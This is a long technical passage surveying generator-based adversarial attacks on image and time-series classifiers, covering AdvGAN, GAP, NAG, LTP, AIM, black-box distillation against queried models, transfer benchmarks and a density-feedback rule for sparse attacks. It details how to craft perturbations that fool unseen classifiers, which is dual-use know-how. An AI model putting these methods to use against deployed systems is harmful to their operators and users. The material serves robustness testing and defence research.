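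With the full loss, AdvGAN's success rates on undefended classifiers are 97.9% and 98.3% on two MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they are 94.7% on ResNet-32 and 99.3% on Wide ResNet-34. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gives the CIFAR-10 figures in this order, but *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) swaps them. The order matters when comparing AdvGAN with AI-GAN, which scored 95.4% on ResNet-32 and 95.8% on Wide ResNet-34. With the figures as *AdvGAN++* gives them, AI-GAN narrowly beats AdvGAN on ResNet-32 and loses on Wide ResNet-34, and swapping them reverses both results.

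Xiao and colleagues used human judges to test whether their perturbed images looked realistic. They perturbed 100 photographs to make the classifier Inception v3 assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, and succeeded on all 100. Fifty paid workers saw pairs of clean and perturbed images for two seconds each and chose the more realistic one. They picked the perturbed image in 49.4% of 500 choices, about the rate expected from guessing. The sampling error for 500 choices is about 4.4 percentage points either way.

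The perturbed images looked natural, but the discriminator may not be the reason. Each perturbation was limited to 0.01 under $L_\infty$, less than three brightness levels out of 255, and PGD's perturbations might well have passed the same test. The study included neither PGD nor a generator trained without a discriminator.

### Three designs without a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network (an ATN) to produce images that the classifier assigns to a chosen class $t$. Their loss compares the classifier's output on the new image with an edited copy of its output on the clean one:

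$$\beta\, L_2(x', x) + L_2\big(f(x'),\, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

Here $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance and $f$ outputs probabilities. The function $r$ raises the target class's probability to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If the classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target, $r$ returns 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The original class stays in second place, on the theory that an output close to the original needs a smaller change to the image. Training uses the classifier's own outputs, so it needs no labels.

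This design does not cap the perturbation, and $\beta$ only sets how heavily the loss penalizes it. On MNIST, the simplest of three network architectures reached the target class for 69.1% of digits with $\beta = 0.01$, 84.1% with 0.005 and 95.9% with 0.001, but the digits resembled the originals less as $\beta$ fell. A success rate from this design therefore means little without a measure of how much the images changed.

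On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked the classifier Inception-ResNet v2 with four target classes: binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra. Networks that redrew the whole image succeeded on 57% to 92% of photographs, depending on the class and the network design. Networks that only added a perturbation succeeded on 43% to 86% for three of the classes and at most 0.2% for volcano, even though Baluja and Fischer had used volcano to tune the training settings.

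Poursaeed and colleagues objected that this approach sets no fixed bound on the perturbation, which could make the changes visible. Their own design, GAP, rescales the generator's output before adding it to the image:

$$\delta = G(x) \cdot \min\left(1,\, \frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right)$$

Every perturbation meets the budget during and after training. The untargeted loss is $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. Taking the logarithm for each image separately reduces the weight of images that the classifier already gets badly wrong. These images would otherwise dominate the average because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The targeted loss is $\log H_t$, where $H_t$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target class.

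GAP changed the predicted label of 98.3% of ImageNet validation images on Inception v3, 84.1% on VGG-19 and 80.8% on VGG-16, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. This percentage, called the fooling rate, differs from the attack success rate because it also counts changed predictions on images that the classifier had already mislabelled. Targeted attacks made Inception v3 predict the chosen class for 89.1% of images, averaged over ten classes.

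GAP can also produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern used for all images. The generator receives a fixed random pattern instead of an image and learns to output a perturbation that fools the classifier on as many images as possible. Applying a universal perturbation takes almost no computation, since the attacker adds the same stored pattern to every image. An earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds such a pattern by adding up perturbations for individual images. With the same budget of 10 levels, it reached fooling rates of about 78% on both VGG-16 and VGG-19, while GAP reached 83.7% and 80.1%, respectively. Under an $L_2$ budget, however, the earlier method beat GAP on ResNet-152, 88.5% to 79.5%.

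GAP's targeted attacks on Inception v3 worked better when the generator took the image as input. The average success rate was 89.1% with a separate perturbation for each image, compared with 52.0% with one perturbation for all images. On VGG-16, though, GAP's untargeted universal perturbation fooled the classifier more often (83.7%) than its image-dependent ones (80.8%). An image-dependent generator could have output the universal perturbation every time, so its training must have failed to find the best available solution.

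The third design models a whole distribution of universal perturbations. In NAG, short for Network for Adversary Generation, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) feed the generator ten random numbers $z$, and each draw gives a different perturbation. The last layer applies $10 \tanh$, which keeps every value between −10 and 10 brightness levels. The loss has two parts:

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c), \qquad L_d = -\sum_n d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big)$$

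The fooling loss $L_f$ depends on $q'_c$, the probability the classifier assigns to its original prediction after the perturbation is added. The loss is 4.6 at $q'_c = 0.99$ but only 0.11 at $q'_c = 0.1$, so training concentrates on images for which $q'_c$ is still high. The diversity loss $L_d$ rewards the generator for increasing the cosine distance between the classifier's outputs when two different perturbations from the batch are added to the same image.

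NAG's average fooling rates over 100 random draws ranged from 77.6% on VGG-16 to 96.4% on the older network CaffeNet. NAG outperformed the earlier universal method on five of six classifiers for which that method had results, and trailed it by less than a percentage point on VGG-16. On ResNet-152, NAG's fooling rate rose from 61.5% with 1,000 training images to 87.2% with the usual 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000.

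| Design | Generator's input | What limits the perturbation | Trained discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Image | $L_2$ penalty above a bound | Yes |
| ATN | Image | $L_2$ penalty | No |
| GAP | Image, or a fixed pattern | Rescaling to the budget | No |
| NAG | Random numbers | Tanh scaled to the budget | No |

The label "GAN" is therefore often used loosely. Mopuri and colleagues describe NAG as inspired by GANs, with the frozen classifier in place of the discriminator. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) call their attack on time-series classifiers a "generative adversarial attack", but it has no discriminator, and they suggest one for future work. Unlike a frozen classifier, a discriminator adapts to the generator during training. Without a discriminator, training is an ordinary minimisation, which avoids the instability of a two-player game but lacks a learned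 check on realism.

### Soft penalties and hard limits

The AdvGAN paper tests its attack under an $L_\infty$ limit, but its hinge loss penalises the perturbation's $L_2$ length. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ length of 8.4, and a perturbation of the same length could instead change fewer pixels by much more than 0.3. The hinge loss therefore cannot enforce the $L_\infty$ limit, and something outside the three loss terms has to enforce it.

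To enforce a hard $L_\infty$ limit, GAP rescales the whole perturbation by one factor, while NAG uses tanh to bound each value separately. If one of GAP's output values is 20, the rest are 5 and the budget is 10, rescaling halves them all, and most of the image changes by only 2.5. In NAG, one extreme value does not shrink the others, but part of the budget can still go unused because tanh gets close to its limits only for inputs of large magnitude.

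Baronov and colleagues deal with this by changing the generator's last step after training. The generator trains with $\epsilon \tanh(G(x))$, which has a usable gradient, and then attacks with $\epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(G(x))$, which moves every value by the full budget, as FGSM does. Because the attack perturbations differ somewhat from those used in training, the tester should measure success with the sign version.

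### What the generator takes as input

AdvGAN and the ATNs do not take the target class as an input, so each target needs its own generator. Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks for MNIST, one per digit, and 20 for ImageNet, where they tested five combinations of design and method on four target classes each. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way would be impractical. One of their MNIST designs had an average success rate of 82.5%, but all ten networks succeeded on only 283 of 1,000 digit images.

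A conditional generator takes the target class as a second input. Bai and colleagues trained theirs by drawing a random target for each image. They also gave the discriminator a second output that classifies perturbed images, and made that output harder to fool by also training it on images perturbed by a separate attack. On CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10, one generator averaged 87.8% success across all 100 target classes, whereas AdvGAN would have needed a separate generator for each class. On CIFAR-10, success against Wide ResNet-34 averaged 95.8% but ranged from 88.9% to 98.9% across classes, so here too a single average can hide weak targets.

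*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) describes an attacker that creates images of a given class from scratch. Although the attacker is class-conditional, it needs new training for each target class.

The generator can also receive the classifier's internal activations. Mangla and colleagues replaced AdvGAN's input image with features from the target classifier's last convolutional layer, plus random noise. This raised the attack success rate from 94.7% to 97.2% on ResNet-32 and from 99.3% to 99.9% on Wide ResNet-34. They limited the perturbations with a plain $L_2$ penalty and did not report how large the perturbations were, so larger perturbations could explain these small gains. When Baluja and Fischer gave their networks both the image and the activations of a late layer, the success rate hardly changed. Using such features also requires the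 attacker to run part of the target classifier on every new image, which removes a main advantage of AdvGAN.

### How training fails, and how it shows

An attack generator can collapse as GANs tend to, even when trained without a discriminator. Baluja and Fischer found that their perturbation-only networks mostly ignored the input image. One network added nearly the same ghostly piece of a soccer ball to every photograph and still succeeded on 78.8% of them.

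A generator can therefore have a high success rate even if it produces nearly the same perturbation for every image. A tester can check for this by adding each image's perturbation to a different image. If the success rate barely falls, the generator has in effect learned a universal perturbation. The large gap between GAP's targeted success rates for universal and image-dependent perturbations suggests that much stronger perturbations exist for individual images.

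For generators with random inputs, Mopuri and colleagues count how many labels make up 95% of the classifier's predictions on perturbed images. If a few labels dominate, the perturbations probably all exploit the same weakness. On ResNet-50, changing the weight of the diversity loss moved this count and the fooling rate in opposite directions:

| Weight of diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
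|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Diversity can justify a somewhat lower average success rate, because a tester can try several perturbations on an image if the first fails. However, the figures above are averages for single perturbations and do not measure how many images all of them would fail on.

Unstable training is mainly a risk for designs with a discriminator. According to *Distributional Adversarial Networks* (2017), the generator and discriminator oscillate strongly between iterations, and a slight imbalance in their capacity often makes training diverge. The attack's success rate would then jump between checkpoints (saved copies of the network) or between runs with different random seeds. Squared losses help, and Mangla and colleagues also used label smoothing, which gives the discriminator less extreme targets than zero and one.

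When researchers test their own defence with an unstable attacker, the attacker's last checkpoint may make the defence look better than it is. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), which proposes a defence, trains AdvGAN from scratch against it and reports AdvGAN's most successful checkpoint. Underestimating a defence this way is better than overestimating it, although choosing the checkpoint on separate images would be cleaner. Mopuri and colleagues held out 1,000 images to decide when to stop training.

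Zhang and colleagues found that AdvGAN's perturbations grow rapidly when the generator is applied repeatedly to its own output, because it treats each perturbed image as a new starting point and nothing keeps the result close to the original. Measuring the distance from the original after every pass reveals the problem immediately. To limit this growth, they gave the generator both the current and the original image, and penalised both the length of each step and the total distance from the original.

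Visible texture is easiest to spot in a magnified image of the perturbation. Generators often enlarge their internal feature maps with deconvolution layers, which tend to leave checkerboard patterns. Two of Baluja and Fischer's network designs for redrawing images had this problem. A third used plain resizing instead and avoided the checkerboards, but its images were noticeably smooth. Gradient attacks also leave artefacts. On time series, Baronov and colleagues saw high-frequency noise from FGSM and its iterative version, and found that neither the generator nor the gradient attacks were consistently harder to notice.

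### What a generator gains over PGD

The 2017 designs and AdvGAN report high success rates on undefended classifiers but no PGD results on the same images, so they cannot settle which attack is stronger there. Baronov and colleagues do compare a generator with an iterative gradient attack, the ten-step I-FGSM, on three classifiers and three sets of time series. The fooling rates in per cent, with I-FGSM first and the single-pass generator second, were:

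| Classifier | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11.3 / 18.5 | 82.0 / 71.3 | 87.3 / 78.9 |
| PatchTST | 67.4 / 66.1 | 96.9 / 77.3 | 89.3 / 95.1 |
| ResCNN | 88.7 / 45.6 | 98.9 / 87.3 | 96.9 / 97.3 |

I-FGSM outperformed the generator in six of the nine comparisons, some by a wide margin, even though the generator's figures are the best among several network designs. The generator's largest advantage, on the LSTM classifier for PowerCons, looks like a failure of the gradient attack. One-step FGSM scored 36.1% there, three times the score of ten-step I-FGSM, and a careful tester would have tried other step sizes and random restarts. A version of the generator that runs several times reached 67.4%, so a trained attacker can find perturbations where a poorly performing gradient search gets stuck. AdvGAN was also more effective than PGD against one adversarially trained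 MNIST classifier.

Baronov and colleagues also trained generators to copy I-FGSM's perturbations, which worked better than one would expect if the generators had to average scattered maxima. On Strawberry, the largest of the three data sets, the best copies nearly matched I-FGSM, and one network design surpassed it on two classifiers. I-FGSM starts from the clean input rather than a random point, so each input has a single perturbation to copy, and the inputs have only 235 values. Copying PGD's perturbations of images should be much harder, because PGD starts from random points and an image has many thousands of values.

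The gain in speed is much clearer. GAP needs 0.28 milliseconds per image on Inception v3, which would cover the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 14 seconds. But PGD is already fast on small images. Bai and colleagues add a PGD time of 0.7 seconds to AdvGAN's published timings, which are for 1,000 images. If the PGD figure is for the same number, a generator that took an hour to train would save time only after about five million images. PGD is therefore the better choice for a one-off test of a classifier whose weights are known.

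## Getting a generator's perturbations to fool classifiers it was not trained on

The case for using a generator is stronger when the tester cannot see the target classifier's weights, because gradient attacks then also need a surrogate model, and plain ones such as I-FGSM tend to overfit it. A tester who can query the target can use its outputs to train a local copy to attack. Without queries, the tester has to train the generator on an existing surrogate and hope that its perturbations also fool the target.

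### Training a copy of the target with queries

AdvGAN's black-box version relies on distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Xiao and colleagues submit images to the target $b$, record its outputs and fit a local copy $f$ to them:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\, H(f(x), b(x))$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy between the two outputs. The images come from outside the target's training set, which an attacker would probably not have. AdvGAN then trains against the copy as if it were the target.

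A copy that stays fixed from then on works badly. It matches the target on ordinary images, but the generator learns to produce inputs on which the copy errs, and no image in the copy's training set showed how the target behaves on those. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternate between two updates:

1. With the copy frozen, they update the generator and discriminator on AdvGAN's usual loss.
2. With the generator frozen, they submit its latest perturbed images to the target and update the copy on both clean and perturbed images:

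$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\, H(f(x), b(x)) + \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x + G(x)),\, b(x + G(x))\big)$$

Suppose the copy gives a perturbed photograph of a cat a 90% probability of being a dog, while the target still gives it an 80% probability of being a cat. The cross-entropy on this image is 1.86, and it would be 0.50 if the copy's probabilities matched the target's. The second update moves the copy's probabilities towards the target's, and the generator then has to produce a perturbation that also fools the corrected copy.

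The targeted success rates in per cent were:

| Data set | Target classifier | Fixed copy | Copy updated with the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST | B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST | C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 10.3 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3 | 81.8 |

The copy had the same architecture as classifier C, which probably explains why the fixed copy did best against C. Updating the copy matters more when the architectures differ, as they usually will if the attacker knows nothing about the target. On CIFAR-10, updating the copy recovers most of the success AdvGAN has when the attacker knows the target's weights, which was 94.7% and 99.3% on the two classifiers tested.

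The generator's gradients come only from the copy, so its perturbations still have to transfer to the target, although Xiao and colleagues present this as a black-box attack that does not depend on transfer. The updates make transfer easier by correcting the copy on the inputs the generator produces.

The AdvGAN paper does not report how many queries distillation took. The perturbations change during training, so every pass through the training images needs a new query for each image. With 50,000 images and 60 passes, that would be three million queries. Square Attack averaged 73 queries per image against an ImageNet ResNet-50, so three million would cover about 41,000 images, although those attacks were untargeted and AdvGAN's were targeted. Distillation therefore makes most sense when the attacker can query without limit for a while and then loses access, or has a very large number of images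 to attack.

### Losses that aim for transfer

Without queries, the target plays no part in training, and the designer can only choose what the loss rewards on the surrogate. GAP's loss depends on the surrogate's output for the perturbed image alone. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, compare it with the output for the clean image. Their generator maximises a "relativistic" cross-entropy:

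$$L_{rel} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x') - f(x),\; y\big)$$

Here $f$ returns raw scores, and CE converts their differences into probabilities before taking the cross-entropy with the true label $y$.

Suppose the classifier scores a perturbed image at 3, 2 and 0 for three classes, and the first class is the true one. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.35, whatever the clean image's scores were. The relativistic loss instead applies cross-entropy to the perturbed scores minus the clean scores. If the clean scores were 5, 1 and 0, the differences are −2, 1 and 0, and the loss is 3.35. If the clean scores were also 3, 2 and 0, the differences are all zero and the loss is 1.10. The relativistic loss therefore rewards the generator for how far it moves the scores.

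The relativistic loss also gives a larger gradient early in training. For example, if the clean scores are 5, 1 and 0 and the perturbation has no effect yet, the gradient with respect to the true class's score has a magnitude of 0.02 under the ordinary loss and 0.67 under the relativistic one.

A cross-domain attack uses a generator trained on one kind of image to fool classifiers of another. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, cartoons or medical images and used them against classifiers of photographs.

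Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (LTP), ignore the surrogate's final output altogether. Their method runs the clean image through the surrogate and records the features $f_\ell(x)$ at a middle layer $\ell$. The generator then outputs a new image, which they clip to within the budget to get $x'$ and run through the surrogate in turn. Training pushes the two sets of features apart by maximising the sum of their squared differences:

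$$L_{feat} = \|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')\|_F^2$$

The loss needs no labels. Nakka and Salzmann chose middle layers because these respond mainly to textures, and they found that texture features are similar across architectures. The earliest layers respond to edges and colours, and changing their outputs substantially takes a large perturbation. The last layers respond to whole objects in ways that are more specific to one network and task.

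They compared LTP with GAP and the cross-domain attack on five ImageNet classifiers, using each in turn as the surrogate, with changes of up to 10 brightness levels. Their published averages for generators trained on comics and paintings include attacks on the surrogate itself, while those for ImageNet do not. Leaving the surrogate out throughout gives these average fooling rates in per cent:

| Attack | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on comics | Trained on paintings |
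|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 73.5 | 71.3 | 66.5 |
| Cross-domain attack | 76.5 | 75.8 | 71.3 |
| LTP | 86.8 | 88.6 | 85.0 |

Naseer and colleagues attribute their attack's cross-domain success to a "contrastive" signal in the relativistic loss that does not depend on the kind of training image. These figures modestly support that explanation. The relativistic loss beats GAP's by 3.0 points with ImageNet training and by 4.5 to 4.8 points with comics or paintings, but GAP's ordinary loss also works quite well on photographs after training on comics. The kind of training image still matters to some extent, since all three attacks became much weaker when Nakka and Salzmann trained the generators on chest X-rays.

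DSVA (dual self-supervised ViT features attack) also works on features, but takes them from two vision transformers trained without labels. According to Wang and colleagues, DINO's features describe the image's overall structure and MAE's describe local texture. Training minimizes a loss that sums the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features in both networks. The idea is that features learned without labels should depend less on any one classifier.

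### AIM: a guiding image for targeted attacks

An untargeted generator only has to disrupt the features of the original image, but a targeted one has to produce features that other classifiers associate with a chosen class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) introduced TTP, which trains a generator to match the distribution of perturbed images to that of real target-class images in the surrogate's feature space. *AIM* (Li, Ma and Jiang, 2025) gives the generator more direct information by supplying a guiding image $x_g$ from the target class along with the image to perturb.

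A small module shrinks the guiding image to the size of the generator's internal feature map $h$. It applies convolutions to the shrunken image to compute a scale $\alpha$ and a shift $\beta$, then replaces $h$ with $(1 + \alpha)h + \beta$. The perturbation can therefore depend on both the guiding image and the original.

The training loss has one part for the surrogate's raw scores and one for its middle-layer features:

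$$L_{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x') - f(x_g)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big(0,\; m - \|f(x') - f(x)\|\big)^2$$

$$L_{sim} = \cos\big(f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x)\big) - \cos\big(f_\ell(x'), f_\ell(x_g)\big)$$

Both parts pull the perturbed image towards the guiding image and push it away from the clean one. In the score loss, the push stops once the perturbed image's scores are a distance $m$ from the clean scores. Li and colleagues set $m$ to 0.2, which is small for raw scores, so the push probably matters only early in training.

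With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, AIM made ten classifiers (including the surrogate) predict the target class for 61.5% of images on average, compared with 42.6% for TTP. On the three transformers among them, AIM averaged 21.0% and TTP averaged 5.8%. AIM reached 42.1% with only the feature loss and 16.5% with only the score loss, so most of its success depends on features.

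These averages cover only three target classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. Success also depends on the guiding image. For the owl, it averaged 57.2% with random guiding images and 65.1% with the better of two that Li and colleagues chose by hand.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues reverses the order of the two methods, with AIM averaging 23.2% and TTP 29.9%. Another generator, M3D, which trains against two surrogates and penalises disagreement between them, averaged 46.8%. Five of the benchmark's thirteen classifiers have defences, and four of those held every targeted generator below 4%, but TTP also leads AIM on the eight undefended ones, by 40.9% to 33.8%. The benchmark uses the target labels that come with its images and, by default, a smaller surrogate, so AIM's advantage may be specific to the classes or surrogates its designers chose. L2T, a per-input attack that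 learns which image transformations to average over, reached 56.6% with 300 steps per image, higher than any targeted generator in the benchmark.

### The February 2026 benchmark

For untargeted attacks, the benchmark has 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 under $L_\infty$ and thirteen classifiers. Four are convolutional networks, including the default surrogate, ResNet-50. Four are vision transformers, and five have defences. The overall averages mix these groups, so the table also gives averages for the unseen, undefended classifiers, in per cent:

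| Attack | Type | All 13 classifiers | Three unseen convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Per-input, with altered images and surrogates | 91.2 | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| DRA | Per-input, on a retrained surrogate | 86.4 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| MEF | Per-input, gradient-based | 77.5 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1 | 99.0 | 78.9 |
| Cross-domain attack | Generator | 69.6 | 97.8 | 60.8 |
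| GRA | Per-input, gradient-based | 67.9 | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| DSVA | Generator | 58.5 | 90.0 | 53.0 |
| MI-FGSM | Per-input, gradient-based | 38.3 | 49.6 | 22.8 |

LTP is almost perfect on the three unseen convolutional networks and slightly beats even OPS there. Across all seven unseen, undefended classifiers, LTP averages 87.5%, close to DRA's 88.2%. DRA's 11-point lead in the overall average therefore comes almost entirely from the defended classifiers. OPS leads LTP by nine points on the same seven, mainly because LTP is much weaker on two of the four transformers. LTP scores 53.5% on ViT and 69.7% on PiT, but 98.4% on Visformer and 94.1% on Swin.

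DSVA was designed to transfer across architectures, and it beats LTP on ViT, 56.3% to 53.5%. But it trails LTP by more than 30 points on each of the other three transformers, even though Wang and colleagues describe its results as balanced. Features from self-supervised networks are therefore not clearly better than those from the middle layers of an ordinary classifier.

The comparison is partly unequal because a generator is trained on a whole set of images, while a typical gradient attack uses only the surrogate and the image it is attacking. DRA is closer to a generator in this respect because it fine-tunes the surrogate on training data so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. It then runs an ordinary per-input attack on the surrogate. The two approaches could be combined by training LTP's generator against DRA's surrogate. Wang and colleagues did not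 test combinations, and they warn that comparing attacks of different types can mislead for this reason.

The untargeted per-input attacks all get ten steps, but MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, while GRA and MEF combine gradients from several nearby points. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much extra gradients can add. Its attack, GGS, computes 20 gradients at each of its ten steps. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same budget, GGS averaged 82.1% over nine classifiers, compared with 36.5% for MI-FGSM and 73.4% for GRA. These classifiers differ from those in the benchmark, so the 82.1% is not directly comparable with LTP's 75.1%.

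GGS uses 200 gradients per image, which also changes how many images a tester needs before training a generator saves time. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP for one pass through about 1.28 million ImageNet images. Counting only forward and backward passes through the surrogate, that is as much work as running GGS on 6,400 images. GGS would therefore be faster for a tester with 1,000 images, but LTP would be faster for the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000.

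The generators may also have trained against different surrogates, which the benchmark's table for generators does not list. The cross-domain attack and LTP succeed on ResNet-50 about as often as on VGG-16, but two weaker generators, ADA and GE-AdvGAN, succeed far less often on ResNet-50 (71.7% and 68.1%) than on VGG-16 (89.4% and 90.1%). That gap would be surprising if ADA and GE-AdvGAN had trained against ResNet-50.

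Plain PGD can outperform a generator when the surrogate and budget are different. When Li and colleagues ran untargeted attacks from VGG-16 with a budget of 10/255, the average accuracy of ten classifiers fell to 42.5% under PGD and 51.3% under the cross-domain attack. PGD was also stronger against the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers, so its lead did not come only from its near-perfect success on VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19. The benchmark's large gap between this generator and MI-FGSM therefore should not be taken as a general rule.

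### Sparse generators and a feedback rule

How a study enforces the perturbation budget can reverse a transfer comparison, as it did for the sparse attacks that Song and Jung tested in November 2026. When only the average density had to be near 10%, the three generators GPG, TSAA and EGS-TSSA transferred better to unseen convolutional networks than any gradient attack. The best gradient attack succeeded on 20% of images. It was a version of sPGD, which uses gradient steps to adjust which pixels to change and by how much. On five transformers, the generators averaged 7% to 9% and sPGD averaged 7%.

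Under a strict 10% density limit for each image, most of GPG's and TSAA's perturbations were too dense and counted as failures. Success over all ten classifiers was 8.0% for GPG and 6.4% for TSAA, compared with 12.8% for the gradient attack PGD$_0$ and 13.6% for sPGD, also a gradient attack.

All three generators train on a loss of the form $L_{adv} + \lambda L_{spa}$, where the second term penalises changed pixels. The designer sets the weight $\lambda$ in advance, but the density it leads to differs between attacks and shifts during training. Song and Jung's remedy, density feedback control, adjusts $\lambda$ after every epoch. If $\rho_t$ is the average density in epoch $t$ and $\rho^*$ the target, the rule is

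$$e_t = \frac{\rho_t}{\rho^*} - 1, \qquad \Delta_t = \kappa\, e_t + (1 - c)\,\Delta_{t-1}$$

The next epoch's weight is $\lambda_t + \Delta_t$, or zero if that sum is negative. The relative error $e_t$ is positive when the perturbations are too dense, which pushes $\lambda$ up. Each adjustment $\Delta_t$ includes part of the previous one, and the damping $c$ sets how quickly that part fades. The gain $\kappa$ is the starting weight rounded down to a power of ten, which scales the adjustments to suit each attack.

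Suppose $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ both start at 0.0001, $c$ is 0.5 and the target is 10%. If the first epoch's density is 30%, the error is 2 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.0003. If the density then drops to 6%, the error is −0.4, but half of the previous adjustment carries over, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.00036. If the next density is 5%, $\lambda$ falls to 0.00034. With $c = 1$, nothing would carry over and $\lambda$ would fall as soon as the density dropped below the target. Song and Jung saw the same pattern when they trained GPG with $c = 0.5$. Its density first fell to between 4% and 5%, then recovered and ended at 10.8%.

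The rule brought the average density of all three generators within one percentage point of the target in a single training run. Success rates under the per-image limits, averaged over the ten classifiers, were, in per cent:

| Attack | 10% limit, fixed weight | 10% limit, feedback | 12% limit, fixed weight | 12% limit, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | 8.0 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| TSAA | 6.4 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 22.2 |
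| EGS-TSSA | 9.5 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 13.3 |

With feedback, TSAA clearly beats sPGD at both limits. GPG ties with sPGD at 10% and beats it at 12%, where sPGD reaches 14.8%. However, the gradient attacks in this comparison use no techniques designed to improve transfer, such as momentum or transformed images.

Better density control accounts for less than half of the gain. TSAA gained 9.3 points at the 10% limit, of which 3.8 came from changes in which images met the limit and 5.5 from higher success on the same images. For GPG, the corresponding figures were 2.6 and 3.2 points. Song and Jung found that a generator with a fixed weight keeps replacing its chosen pixels, and that the discarded pixels are often more useful than random ones. With feedback, the weight falls once the density is below the target, so the generator can add effective pixels again.

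EGS-TSSA did not benefit from feedback because it can only change pixels in regions that the surrogate's features mark as important. Feedback improved its proposed perturbations only outside those regions, and the mask that enforces the restriction then removed the improvement. A pixel's importance to the surrogate is evidently an imperfect guide to whether changing it will help fool other classifiers.

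The gains varied by target, with GPG's success rising from 35.8% to 62.9% on DenseNet-161 but falling from 18.4% to 13.5% on Inception v3. The study covers one surrogate and one target density, and bases its account of the training process on one GPG run per setting.

### Why a generator's perturbations might transfer better

LTP's success could come from its feature loss or from training one network on many images. To separate the two effects, Nakka and Salzmann kept the loss but replaced the generator with ten steps of PGD on each image. PGD fooled the surrogate on 94% to nearly 100% of images, but its fooling rate on the other classifiers averaged only 41.8%, compared with 86.8% for the generator. GAP, a generator trained with an ordinary classification loss, averaged 73.5% in the same setting. Using a generator instead of PGD added 45 points, and using LTP's loss instead of GAP's added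 about 13.

In the benchmark, ILA, a per-input attack that also pushes features apart at one layer, averaged 37.7%, about the same as MI-FGSM and half of LTP's figure. This is also good evidence that sharing weights across images prevents a generator from overfitting the surrogate. But OPS and MEF avoid much of that overfitting without a generator.

The choice of layer also matters, though similarity between networks does not fully explain why. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against layers at different depths, and the middle ones transferred best in almost every case. They also measured how similar the features of different networks are, using centred kernel alignment, where a score of 1 means essentially the same. The layers they attacked in ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.76, while a pair of earlier layers scored 0.83 and the last layers they compared scored 0.74.

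*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) used a different similarity measure, found that the first layers were the most alike across networks, and attacked those instead. Nakka and Salzmann's results for different layers are evidence against that choice. A good layer probably must be similar across networks and also easy to disrupt with a small perturbation.

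LTP's perturbations seem to exploit only a few shared features. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that LTP left 424 of the 512 channels in VGG-16's attacked layer largely unaffected. The eight channels it changed most all respond to circular textures. The generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image, so LTP comes close to learning a universal perturbation.

This would explain why the content of the training set matters little. Comics work as well as photographs, and in Nakka and Salzmann's tests with a SqueezeNet surrogate, the benefit of more ImageNet images levelled off at around 5,000. It would also fit the benchmark's results on transformers. A texture that disrupts convolutional networks may have less effect on ViT than on Visformer and Swin, which retain some of the local processing of those networks.

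If a generator fools classifiers mainly through one texture, other textures should succeed on images where that one fails. Nakka and Alahi tested this by training separate generators, each against a single channel. They trained all 512 briefly, kept the 40 that transferred best to one held-out classifier, and then trained those in full. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10 brightness levels, the top-ranked generator fooled 16 convolutional classifiers at an average rate of 84.0%, compared with 71.5% for LTP. Its average on seven transformers was only 25.0%, though this was still higher than the 18.9% of the best earlier generator. Trying ten generators in turn, at one query each, raised the averages to 93.9% on the convolutional classifiers and 44.9% on the transformers.

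The preliminary round took 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours in total, so this approach loses much of a generator's speed advantage unless the tester can reuse the results many times.

Another explanation, from research on gradient attacks, is that perturbations transfer better when the surrogate's loss stays high all around them. At such a "flat" maximum, a small difference between two classifiers should matter less than at a sharp peak. GGS looks for flat maxima by averaging gradients at nearby points, and it picks each point by moving a random distance in the direction of the previous gradient. Picking points this way, rather than purely at random, raised average success on unseen classifiers from 63.7% to 79.9%.

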